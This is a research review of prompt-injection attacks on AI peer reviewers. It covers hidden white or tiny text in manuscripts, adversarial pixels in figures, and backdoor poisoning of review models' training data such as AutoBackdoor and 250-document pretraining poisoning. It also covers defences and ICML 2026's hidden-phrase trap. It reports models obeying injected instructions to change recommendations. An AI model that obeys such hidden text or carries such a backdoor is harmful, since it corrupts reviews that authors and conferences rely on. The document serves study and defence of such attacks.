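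The hidden text also made the models find fewer flaws. The share of reviews that identified all the planted flaws fell from 18.9 to 8.5 percent overall, and from 56.3 to 25.6 percent for flaws in the methods. Reviewers who ignore the AI's verdict and only want help finding problems get a worse list, even though the hidden text recommends acceptance and never mentions the flaws.

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 on 180 manuscripts in critical care and cardiology, half of them preprints and half published articles. Each model first recommended acceptance or rejection. The researchers then inserted white text that asked for the opposite. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4 percent). The rate ranged from 57.2 percent for Claude to 100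 percent for DeepSeek. Claude refused to review 19 of the manuscripts after detecting the text.

That figure mostly measures attacks that authors have no reason to attempt. The models initially accepted between 82 and 98 percent of the manuscripts, so 643 of the 720 hidden texts were instructions to reject. Only 77 were instructions to accept, and 58 of those (75 percent) succeeded. That rate is still high, but it comes from a small number of reviews. Some recommendations might also have changed if the models had reviewed the same file twice.

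### Attacks through figures

Some AI reviewers also look at a paper's figures, so an author can try to manipulate the review through them too. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaperGuard, a benchmark for testing attacks through both text and images. It contains 1,136 papers from ICLR and F1000Research, a publishing platform that covers many sciences.

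PaperGuard's score changes are smaller than they look because they are totals across eight aspects of a paper, including originality, soundness and clarity. The model rates each aspect from 1 to 10, so an increase of 14 points averages less than 2 points per aspect. The researchers give the largest possible change as 80 points, but it is 72, since each rating can change by at most 9. Separately, they count an attack as successful if the overall rating rises by at least 1 point.

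By that definition, text instructions succeeded in 80 percent of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72 percent against GPT-4o and 68 percent against GPT-4.1. The average total increases were 14.1, 6.7 and 9.4 points, respectively. The main change in the reviews was less criticism. GPT-4o's reviews contained on average 1.4 fewer negative comments but only 0.1 more positive ones.

Attacks on figures work differently, because the altered image need not contain any words. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Humans can't see the changes, but they raised the total score by 9 to 14 points in three small open models.

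Zhao and colleagues present the result as an upper limit on vulnerability because this is a white-box attack, which needs the model's internal parameters. An author could prepare the figure on an open model and hope that it also affects the reviewer's model, but that is a much weaker threat than a sentence anyone can paste into a file. The attack also has no effect on a pipeline that discards figures.

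### Why the studies disagree

Results for the same or similar models sometimes seem to contradict each other. Keuper raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate from 54 to 100 percent, but Li and colleagues found that the same model promoted only 7 to 8 percent of its low-scored papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most vulnerable model in the PaperGuard text experiment, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model of the same generation, was among the most resistant in the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

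The results differ partly because the studies define success differently. If a paper's score rises from 5 to 6, Keuper counts it as accepted and PaperGuard counts the attack as a success, but Li and colleagues do not count the paper as promoted. These definitions cannot explain the whole difference, since *score raised* was also low for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The wording of the instruction probably explains more. Li and colleagues used a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions, and developers have had years to train their models against such commands. Keuper's text called the paper very good and asked for high scores, and PaperGuard drew at random from 12 different instructions. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 strategies on 13 models and found that different models are vulnerable to different strategies. On a scale from 0 to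 35, disguised instructions raised Gemma 3's total score by more than 13 points, while invented expert endorsements lowered it by almost 4, so a test with a single instruction cannot establish that a model is safe. In open models, the best strategies changed the decision in up to 86 percent of cases.

Where the injected text enters the pipeline also matters. Keuper added it in front of the extracted paper, so it always reached the model. PaperGuard's description is ambiguous, because Zhao and colleagues assume that an author can change only the paper, but their formula for text attacks adds the malicious text to the review prompt itself. If they ran the experiment that way, a model trained to trust the prompt would have been more likely to follow the malicious text, and the 80 percent figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would overstate the danger from a real submission.

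A real PDF has to pass through a file parser before it reaches the model. Keuper tested this step separately and found that ChatGPT received both white and tiny text, while Google's Gemini web service received neither, apparently because it read the pages as images. A Gemini model may therefore be easy to manipulate with hidden text but never receive that text through a particular website. When Tomazini and colleagues uploaded Word files to Gemini, the hidden text changed nearly every recommendation. Collu and colleagues also report influencing Gemini through PDFs, so Keuper's result may not hold for every method of hiding text or every version of the service.

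Some models appear resistant to injections because they are bad at the task, and may ignore the attacker's instructions as they ignore the reviewer's. In Keuper's experiment, the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models barely reacted to injections, but they also gave ratings that do not exist on the ICLR scale in 56 to 70 percent of their reviews. Zhao and colleagues found the lowest attack success rate, 46 percent, for a small DeepSeek model that produced a usable review only about 62 percent of the time.

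### Are newer models harder to manipulate?

OpenAI's models have become much more resistant to simple commands. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the hidden instruction promoted 67 percent of low-scored papers with GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and less than 2 percent with GPT-5.4 (March 2026), pooled over the three conferences. GPT-5.4 gives lower scores to begin with, so its papers need a larger increase to be promoted. This explains only part of the difference, because the instruction raised GPT-5.4's scores in only 9.5 percent of cases.

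Sahoo and colleagues also found that most of their strategies barely changed GPT-5's scores. GPT-5-mini was somewhat less resistant, with increases of up to 1.8 points out of 35 for the strategies they single out. Reviewers who use the free or cheap version of a chatbot may therefore get less protection than tests of the flagship model suggest.

Google's models show no such progress. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out over eleven months, and each promoted between 63 and 71 percent of its low-scored papers. Release date alone is also a poor guide to resistance among the Qwen models, where the newer but much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was at least as vulnerable as the older Qwen3-235B at two of the three conferences.

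Even GPT-5.4 does not resist every attack. Xin and colleagues tested it with text that their trained attacker had written for each paper. The attack raised the share of conference-rejected papers that GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted from 32.7 to 51.6 percent. Gemini 3 Flash did far worse, with its share rising from 19.9 to 84.1 percent. The attacker had been trained against a different, open reviewer, and not against either of these models.

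The newest model in any of these experiments is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from May 2026, so the results may not hold for flagship models released since then.

### Checking the file

The most direct defence is to give the model the same text that a human sees. Software can turn each page into an image and apply optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters by their shapes and so misses white text on a white page. The organisers can then give the model only the recognised text, or compare it with the text extracted from the file and have a person check the differences.

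Keuper's parser test supports this approach. PyMuPDF, a widely used extraction program, extracted both white and tiny text. Mistral's OCR product also extracted both from the PDF itself, but not from images of the pages. A product that advertises OCR is therefore not necessarily safe, because it may still read the characters stored in the file.

Comparing the OCR text with the extracted text should also expose the altered font that Li and colleagues used, since OCR would return the copyright notice and extraction would return the instruction. A search for white or tiny letters would miss it. Neither check stops an instruction printed visibly in an appendix that no human reads. OCR also makes mistakes with equations and tables, so a venue would have to sort many harmless differences from the few suspicious ones. Keuper tested only a few parsers, and the share of attacks that this comparison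 would catch across thousands of submissions is unknown.

### Separating and warning

Keeping the reviewer's instructions apart from the manuscript gives only limited protection. Keuper and, in a separate study, Sahoo and colleagues put the instructions in the system prompt, a part of the input that models learn to prioritise, and the paper in the user's message. Their attacks still worked on many models.

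Asking for a stricter review does not solve the problem either. When Choi and colleagues told the models to be critical, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never recommended acceptance, but it recommended minor revisions for every manuscript and gave higher scores than it did without the hidden text.

An explicit warning gives some protection against hidden text that asks for acceptance, but little against text that asks for rejection. Tomazini and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that told the models to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript. The hidden text still changed 76.8 percent of the recommendations, and they conclude that warnings do not meaningfully help. For text that asked for rejection, the success rate fell only from 86 to 81 percent. But for text that asked for acceptance, which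 is what a cheating author wants, it fell from 75 to 40 percent (58 to 31 of 77 cases). With Claude Opus 4, it fell from 15 to 3 of 32 cases.

The warning also led some models to report the hidden text. Claude did so for 98.8 percent of the manuscripts, DeepSeek for 61.1 percent and Gemini for 45.5 percent, while GPT-4 never did. DeepSeek still followed the hidden recommendation in all but one case, so a model can evidently recognise an instruction without resisting it. A report is still useful to a human reviewer, who can discard the review and tell the editor.

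### Searching for suspicious passages

A venue could use a separate program to check each paper for hidden instructions before it reaches the reviewing model. Zhao and colleagues tested several such programs on equal numbers of clean papers, papers with known attacks and papers with attacks new to the program. A general moderation filter caught none of the attacks, because a request for a good review is neither violent nor hateful. A language model asked to judge whole papers caught every attack but also flagged every clean paper.

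PaperGuard's own defence splits a paper into short passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages closest in meaning to known attacks and asks a language model whether any of these passages contains an active instruction. This last step is meant to avoid flagging papers that only discuss prompt injection. The system caught 92.9 percent of the attacks and flagged no clean papers. A similar search caught about 90 percent of manipulated figures.

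Zhao and colleagues also ran the text search on 17 of the 18 preprints Lin collected. It found the instruction in all 17, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, found it in 11. The text search result is encouraging but limited, because Lin's 18 papers contain only six different wordings. An instruction unlike any in the collection would be a harder test, and attackers can make some detectors considerably less effective by adapting their text to them.

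### Training the reviewer against an attacker

SafeReview, developed by Xin and colleagues, changes the reviewing model itself. One language model, the attacker, writes several sentences to insert into a paper. The reviewing model, the open system DeepReviewer-14B, scores the paper with and without them, and the attacker learns to write whatever raises the score most. The reviewer then trains on the attacked papers, with its review of the clean version as the answer to imitate and its manipulated review as the answer to avoid. The two models repeat this process, so the reviewer trains on new attacks as its defences improve.

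Xin and colleagues trained the system on 500 NeurIPS papers and tested it on 1,286 from ICLR 2024. The table shows the results against their smaller Qwen attacker.

| Reviewer | Rejected papers wrongly accepted | Accepted papers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| No defence, under attack | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| One round of training, under attack | 40.5% | 37.5% |
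| SafeReview, under attack | 38.2% | 33.7% |

SafeReview undoes a little more than half of the damage by the first measure, and one round of ordinary training achieves most of that. Against the larger Qwen attacker, SafeReview wrongly accepted 45.3 percent, compared with 46.6 percent after one round and 56.4 percent without a defence. The training does not appear to make the model worse at reviewing honest papers. On clean submissions, SafeReview wrongly accepted 29.5 percent and wrongly rejected 36.7 percent. Both rates are lower than the original model's, one slightly and the other clearly.

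The researchers also compared SafeReview with other defences. A warning in the system prompt reduced wrong acceptances only to 43.6 percent. PromptGuard 2, a small program that detects injections, reduced them to 10.6 percent but caused 88.1 percent of the good papers to be rejected, which Xin and colleagues criticise as severe overblocking. That criticism seems unfair, because the test apparently put an injection in every paper and rejected every paper the detector flagged. A perfect detector would therefore have rejected all the good papers as well. The comparison does not show how often PromptGuard 2 flags clean papers, which is the figure that matters for honest authors.

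Organisers who run several AI reviews of each paper might be able to detect an attack from unusual agreement between the scores, even when the text of the reviews does not reveal it. DeepReviewer produces four ratings, which normally differ. In 140 cases where SafeReview later succeeded, the attack on the undefended model reduced the typical spread between the ratings from 0.88 to 0.09 points, usually because all four became 6. The written reviews remained as varied as before. Checking for agreement between scores may stop working once attackers learn to avoid it.

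SafeReview requires access to the model's parameters, so it suits a conference that runs its own open model. When a reviewer uploads a manuscript to a commercial chatbot, protection depends on how the developer trained the model and which text the website's parser passes to it.

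## How ICML 2026 used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who relied on AI

Conference organisers can exploit the same weakness that authors do. In 2026, ICML hid an instruction in every submitted manuscript, telling any language model that reviewed the file to include certain phrases. Some reviewers who had agreed to work without AI pasted in a model's text anyway, with the phrases still in it. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that they caught 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, as a penalty.

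### Two policies for reviewers

ICML had two policies because its community disagreed about AI. Policy A banned AI completely, and Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand papers and polish reviews. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the organisers surveyed the community twice in November 2025 before choosing this design. One aim was to respect authors who did not want their papers given to a model.

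Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors stated whether they required Policy A or would accept Policy B. ICML then matched papers with compatible reviewers and told each reviewer which policy to follow. Agarwal and colleagues stress that everyone under Policy A had chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

Reviewers' choice of policy was not entirely free. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* required reviewers whose own papers required Policy A to be willing to follow it themselves. The rule is fair because it stops authors from demanding AI-free reviews while using AI to review other people's work. But some reviewers may have accepted the ban on AI because a co-author wanted it for their joint paper.

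### The trap and the penalties

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The hidden instruction told a model to use both in its review. A person then checked every review that a search for the phrases flagged, because a reviewer who had noticed the instruction might quote them to report it. ICML did not use general AI-text detectors, which rely on a review's style.

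The search flagged 795 reviews by Policy A reviewers, about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference. ICML deleted them. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the search had flagged more than half of their reviews, and it deleted the rest of their reviews.

The harshest penalty was desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper without completing its review. A submission to ICML can have a reciprocal reviewer, an author who reviews other papers in return. If the search caught that person, ICML desk-rejected the submission. The 497 rejected papers belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers, so some evidently filled this role for more than one paper. (The first version of the announcement wrongly linked the papers to all 506 reviewers.) ICML had warned before the reviews that reviewers who failed in their duties might lose all their papers, but it rejected only those for which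 they were the reciprocal reviewer.

The penalty was also uneven. The other 108 reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers of an active submission, so they lost their reviews but no paper. Rejecting a paper also penalized its co-authors for someone else's review. Area chairs had to find replacement reviewers, and Agarwal and colleagues expected some reviewers to stop responding after their papers were rejected.

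### The chance of a false accusation

Because the penalties were so severe, the organisers had to know how often a human would write the phrases by coincidence. They based their method on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-wrote the paper, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.

Rao and colleagues draw the marker at random for each review from a large set of candidates. The reviewer knows nothing about the draw, so their writing habits can't depend on it. Rao and colleagues reject the simpler method of choosing a phrase that rarely appears in old reviews, because a rare phrase can still be one person's habit, and the test would then accuse that person repeatedly. Writing habits also change, partly because people read so much AI-generated text.

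They tested three kinds of marker:

- An *opening* consists of five parts, each drawn from a short list, such as "This" or "The" for the first word. The lists allow 2 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 1,200 combinations.
- A *technical term* comes from the 1,000 rarest keywords of papers submitted to ICLR 2024.
- A *citation* combines one of 9,999 common American surnames with one of 11 years, which gives 109,989 invented references.

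The expected number of false flags is the number of human-written reviews multiplied by the chance that each is falsely flagged. Suppose 10,000 people write their own reviews, and by coincidence every review begins with one of the 1,200 openings. Each review has a 1 in 1,200 chance of beginning with the opening drawn for it, so the expected number of false flags is 10,000 × 1/1,200, or about 8. If every review began with one of the 109,989 citations instead, the expected number would be about 0.09.

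These are worst cases, since most human reviews contain no such opening or citation. Rao and colleagues counted how often the candidates appeared in 10,022 ICLR 2021 reviews, written before ChatGPT existed. Dividing the average number of candidates in a review by the size of the set gives the chance that a randomly chosen candidate appears in a given review.

| Marker | Candidates in the set | Average number in a human review | Chance of a false flag per review | Expected false flags in 10,000 reviews |
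|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1,200 | 0.012 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 4.564 | 1 in 219 | 46 |
| Citation | 109,989 | 0.032 | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.003 |

Technical terms would be very unreliable as the only evidence. Each term is rare, but the set is small and a review can contain several of them, so a review may include its assigned term by chance. When Rao and colleagues assigned a random term to each real review, about 0.4 percent of the reviews contained it, close to the calculated rate of 1 in 219.

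The probability of making even one false accusation, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, is at most the expected number of false flags. For citations, this probability is at most 0.3 percent across all 10,000 reviews.

The Bonferroni correction, the standard way to control this rate, would prevent the organisers from flagging anyone. It divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false accusation below 5 percent across 10,022 reviews, the risk for each review would have to be below about 1 in 200,000. The lowest risk the detection method can guarantee for a single review is 1 in 109,989, because the citation set contains 109,989 possible citations.

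Rao and colleagues instead set a limit for all the reviews together. Before looking up which marker belongs to which review, they count every appearance of every candidate marker. The family-wise error rate cannot exceed this total divided by the number of candidates. With 109,989 candidate citations and an acceptable risk of 1 percent, the candidates may appear up to about 1,100 times in total, and they appeared only about 320 times in the ICLR 2021 reviews. If the total is too high, an algorithm excludes the reviews or markers that contribute most until the rest is below the limit. It then checks which reviews contain their own marker. The exclusions can't bias the result because they don't depend on which marker was assigned to which review.

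To test this, Rao and colleagues mixed 100 marked AI reviews into the ICLR reviews. With the risk limit set at 1 percent, the citation test detected all 100 and flagged no other review. At 0.1 percent, it detected 92. At the 1 percent limit, the test based on openings detected only 6 of the 100 among the 2021 reviews, and the test based on technical terms detected none. Results were similar for 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024.

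Because ICML used two phrases, a review is extremely unlikely to contain both by chance. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If each of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews contained one pair, we would expect about 0.000006 false flags. Agarwal and colleagues give a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 for the reviews under Policy A, presumably because many reviews contain several of the phrases, and a review with ten of them contains 45 pairs. Even at that rate, a conference of this size could run the test thousands of times before expecting one false accusation by chance.

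This guarantee covers only coincidence, not how much of a review a model wrote or whether the reviewer had also read the paper. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the reviewer used a model at some point, which was enough to break Policy A.

### How often models insert the markers

The method also depends on models following the hidden instruction. Rao and colleagues added it in white text at the end of ICLR 2024 papers and asked GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for reviews. On average, 98.6 percent of the reviews contained the citation. This average counts GPT-4o twice because the researchers tested it both on the ChatGPT website and through its programming interface. It covers only white text, although their introduction describes it as an average across both models and hiding techniques. With an altered font, the rate was 57 percent for Claude and 3 percent for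 Gemini.

When a second model paraphrased the review, the citation survived in 94 to 100 percent of cases across three models, whereas the chosen openings always disappeared. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether a paper contained hidden text that would make an AI review detectable, it identified the citation instruction in only 19 percent of cases. In some of those cases, it still inserted the citation when they then asked for a review.

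ICML's own tests are more relevant to the 2026 conference. Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested their two-phrase instruction on the leading models, and most followed it more than 80 percent of the time. The organisers suspect that the rate depends on how a model reads the PDF.

### Evidence from real reviews

The flagged reviews are the best evidence so far that hidden text affects real peer review. Researchers choose the model, the prompt and the file-reading software in simulated reviews, whereas the ICML reviewers chose their own. In 795 cases, the tool received the hidden text and followed it, and the reviewer submitted the review without removing the inserted phrases. An author's hidden instruction would have to pass through the same steps to influence a review.

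However, models follow a request for two harmless phrases more readily than a request for a high score. Developers train models to resist obvious manipulation, but a model may treat the phrases as a formatting rule. Li and colleagues' instruction to write only a positive review rarely raised GPT-5.4's scores, while ICML's instruction worked on most leading models. The flagged reviews therefore don't show how many of these tools would have praised a bad paper if told to.

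They also give no rate of vulnerability, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted reviews escaped detection. If models that had read the PDF produced 1,000 of the Policy A reviews, the trap caught about 80 percent of them; if they produced 4,000, about 20 percent. A review could escape because the model ignored the instruction or never received it, or because the reviewer rewrote the text. Reviewers could also have known about the trap, which was public for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless uses, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and pastes the answer into the form.

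Much AI use probably went unnoticed, since more than a fifth of the respondents under the ban in the survey by Kim and colleagues admitted using a model. But some of them may only have asked it to polish their own text without giving it the manuscript, so the trap could not have caught them.

It is also unclear whether the penalties will discourage anyone. Wang, Li and colleagues warn that adopting a defence does not prove it deters people, and they found little research on how people adapt after such a policy. If ICML flags fewer reviews next year, reviewers may be using AI less or deleting the telltale phrases.

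### The dispute over NeurIPS 2026

Later in 2026, NeurIPS adopted the same idea to enforce a narrower rule. Reviewers for its main programme may use chatbots for background research but may not upload the papers, because that would breach confidentiality. For its track of position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS also makes reviewers promise not to write their reviews with AI. If they break that promise, NeurIPS may reject their own submissions to the track.

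The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) gives "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper" as two of the planted phrases. A human might well write either one, but that is not a problem if the organisers drew the phrases at random from a large set for each paper, as ICML did. But Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that she found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the reviewers' copy of her own paper.

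If the phrases were identical too, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply, and NeurIPS would have to estimate how often people use these phrases without being prompted. If only the surrounding instruction was the same, the guarantee could still hold. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective, so outsiders can't check which was the case.

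The trap also led reviewers to suspect authors of planting the hidden text. Sören Auer initially rejected a paper for this reason. He had noticed the text only because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some of it visible. He thinks other reviewers may have done the same without discovering their mistake. The committee says it tells every reviewer who notices the prompts not to penalise the paper, but this helps only if the reviewer reports the text or asks about it.

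Auer's main objection, which he posted on LinkedIn, is that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship of trust on which peer review depends. He also disagrees with banning AI and would prefer a discussion about how reviewers should use it. Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that may remove some bad reviews without solving the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible point of failure.

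Shah, who shared his method with the NeurIPS team, defends it as practical. He says researchers expressed "overwhelming support" for ICML's action because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without making any effort. He is not a neutral judge of the method's popularity, since he helped develop it and ran it at ICML. Still, authors have reason to want something done about pasted AI reviews, and neither Auer nor Atito proposes another way to detect them.

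NeurIPS could probably have avoided the false suspicions by telling all reviewers that the files contained hidden markers. This would also have warned rule-breakers, but ICML's method was public for nearly the whole review period and still caught 506 people.

### Protecting the score or keeping the trap

An author's hidden request for praise and an organiser's hidden marker both rely on the AI model following instructions concealed in the paper. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 experiments on hidden instructions with ChatGPT and Gemini, using NeurIPS and ICLR papers published before November 2022, when few people had access to a capable language model. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78 percent of cases and Gemini in 86 percent. Following an instruction does not necessarily mean giving the paper a higher score.

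Torrielli and colleagues found that hidden text could change a review's tone and recommendation, and that organisers could use the same technique to mark AI-generated reviews. They treat peer review as a strategic interaction between authors, reviewers and organisers, who have different incentives to exploit or restrict AI. Instructions early in a paper had the most influence in their experiments, whereas Li and colleagues got the best results with instructions at the end. The best position may depend on the model or the instruction.

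Any tool that ignores hidden text therefore protects the review score but also disables the conference's trap. If a chatbot reads only visible text, an author can't secretly ask it for praise, and the conference can't secretly mark its output. Training the model to disregard instructions inside documents has the same effect. A model that warns its user about hidden text protects honest reviewers from dishonest authors, but it also reveals the trap to reviewers who are breaking the rules.

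Organisers could look for markers that survive such protection. Rao and colleagues tried small French text, which a system that reads page images can still recognise, and the citation appeared in 92 to 97 percent of reviews. But an author could use this method, or any other that still works for the organisers' markers, to hide a request for a better score.

Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose a pipeline in which the editor first compares the extracted text with the visible page to find anything the author has hidden. If the file appears safe, the editor adds a hidden marker as a trap and sends the paper to the reviewers. The first check protects the reviewers' tools from any hidden text it catches, and it leaves the editor's marker in place because the marker is added afterward. The trap fails if a reviewer's chatbot makes the same comparison, which the editor cannot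 control.

*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* presents an economic model which suggests that some vulnerability to manipulation by authors could be useful. In the model, the market for papers can collapse when AI reviews are easy to produce but inaccurate. If there is a moderate chance of detecting manipulation, only authors with weak papers try it, so detection reveals something about a paper's quality. Referees then do some of their reviewing by hand. Once AI reviews are reasonably accurate, the benefit disappears and strong detection becomes the best policy. The result is theoretical and depends on authors and referees responding to incentives as the model assumes, so it would be a weak reason to leave a real reviewing system open to attack.

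The conflict arises mostly when reviewers use AI privately, because the conference then controls the file but not the tool that reads it. A conference that runs its own AI reviewer already knows that a model wrote the review, so it doesn't need to plant hidden instructions and can remove all hidden text before the model reads the paper.

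## How poisoned training data could bias a review model

An AI reviewer can learn to favour certain papers during training, and a conference that runs its own reviewer cannot prevent this by removing hidden text from manuscripts. Developers build a specialised review model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. During fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples of one task, in this case papers paired with reviews that people wrote of them. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the paired review when it reads each paper.

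Developers can find paper-review pairs at conferences that publish their reviews, such as ICLR. For *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 5,000 pairs from ICLR 2023 to 2025. They kept papers that had a meta-review (the area chair's summary) and removed reviews shorter than 200 tokens, which left 2,247 pairs. These filters remove unfinished and superficial reviews, but a dishonest review would pass both if it were long and detailed.

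Outsiders can add to much of this material. Anyone can submit a paper, and ICLR publishes rejected submissions along with accepted ones. Official reviewers must be invited, but the organizers of a conference that needs thousands of them can't know them all well. Outsiders can influence the decisions only through the papers and reviews. The pretraining text is even more open to outsiders. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

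An attacker who wants to use the fine-tuning data to teach a model to praise papers with a certain feature needs both a paper with that feature and a favourable review of it. This is difficult in practice because authors don't normally review their own papers.

### Backdoors and general contamination

Organisers who test a backdoored model on ordinary papers see nothing wrong, because only papers with the trigger get distorted reviews. General contamination has no trigger and shifts the model's standards for every paper, including those by the attacker's competitors. An author who wants one paper accepted gains little from that, so contamination would better suit someone who wants to promote a whole topic or style of research. Wang, Liu and colleagues also consider contamination resource-intensive, since the attacker has to add a large number of papers to the training data.

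Training data can also become contaminated without an attacker. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied the ICLR 2026 reviews, about a fifth of which the AI-text detector Pangram had classified as AI-generated. A review model trained on these reviews would learn the habits of older models.

One of those habits is giving high scores. When Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review papers from the conference, the average score was 7.3 with a GPT model and 6.1 with a Claude model, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. If the AI-generated reviews in the archive gave similarly high scores, they would raise the average score in the training data by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points. This estimate is only illustrative, because the people who submitted those reviews may have chosen the scores themselves.

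The AI-generated reviews in the archive also agree less with the final decisions than the human reviews do. For 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review, Baumann and colleagues measured how well the average score separated accepted from rejected papers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.822 for human reviews and 0.710 for AI reviews. Part of the gap may arise because papers typically had more human reviews than AI reviews to average, or because area chairs discounted reviews that looked AI-generated.

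### The AutoBackdoor experiment

To test defences, Li, Li and colleagues built AutoBackdoor, a system in which an AI agent carries out a whole poisoning attack. The agent chooses a trigger, writes the poisoned examples, checks that they read naturally and starts the fine-tuning. The attack worked very well on simple tasks. After training on 1,000 clean and 200 poisoned examples, three open models named a particular fast-food chain in their answers to 94 to 96 percent of the test questions that contained the trigger.

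For the review task, the researchers used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, an open model with 14 billion parameters that accepts very long inputs. They tried two triggers, a bland sentence calling the study a milestone in its field and a paragraph of similar statements. Each poisoned example paired a paper containing the trigger with a "strong accept" review, whatever the paper's quality. They then inserted the trigger into 100 ICLR papers that the model had not trained on, and counted the attack as successful if the model recommended "strong accept".

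The researchers compared two ways of training the model. In what they call training from scratch, they started with a Qwen model that could follow general instructions but had not been trained to review. In the other, they first trained the model to review using clean data, then trained it further with poisoned data. They write in the main text that training from scratch used only poisoned data, but in the appendix they describe a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, which fits better with the proportions of poisoned data they report.

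When the model was trained from scratch, the success rate stayed below 23 percent, even with half the data poisoned. The table shows results for the short trigger when the model was first trained on clean reviews.

| Poisoned share in the second stage | Attack success | Success after further training on new clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 30% | 21% | 0% |
| 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 50% | 56% | 0% |

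The paragraph-long trigger reached at most 51 percent.

Li, Li and colleagues conclude that a backdoor takes hold only in a model that can already do the task. Their test on clean papers fits this explanation. Models first trained on clean reviews agreed with GPT-4o's assessment in 65 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 21 to 52 percent for models trained from scratch. But the difference in attack success is less clear than it appears from the headline figures. When 10 or 30 percent of the training data was poisoned, the attack success rate for the models first trained on clean reviews, supposedly the more vulnerable group, stayed below 23 percent, as it did for those trained from scratch. It clearly exceeded 23 percent only when the poisoned share was 40 or 50 percent.

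Li, Li and colleagues also do not report how often an unpoisoned review model would have recommended "strong accept" for the same 100 papers. This comparison is important because in the brand-recommendation task, where they did make it, a clean model already named the target brand in 26 to 36 percent of cases. The threshold for success in the review task is also uncertain, since their example of a manipulated review gives a rating of 8 out of 10.

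The success rates are still lower than in the other tasks, and the researchers suggest that long papers weaken the trigger. A sentence makes up much of a short question but very little of a full paper, so it may influence the output less. They call this a hypothesis and did not test it, for example by putting the same trigger into shortened papers. The results for the longer trigger count slightly against it, because a whole paragraph worked no better than one sentence even though it made up more of the paper.

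The success of poisoning may depend as much on the planted behaviour as on the length of the paper. A model can name a restaurant in one word, but to recommend "strong accept" for a weak paper, it has to write a review that leads to that verdict despite what it has learned about such papers.

### Why 250 documents were enough in another experiment

AutoBackdoor's highest success rate required poisoning half the data in the second stage, which seems far beyond what an outsider could do. Souly and colleagues' results on pretraining are much more worrying. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

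The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and the actual increases exceeded 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

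The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The manipulable part of Wikipedia would make up a share of Dolma more than a thousand times larger than that.

| | Souly and colleagues, main experiment | AutoBackdoor, review task |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
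| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after the trigger | "Strong accept" for a paper containing the trigger |
| What varied | Model size and clean text, for a fixed number of poisoned documents | Poisoned share of the examples |
| Amount of poison | 250 documents, 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens | 10–50% of the examples |
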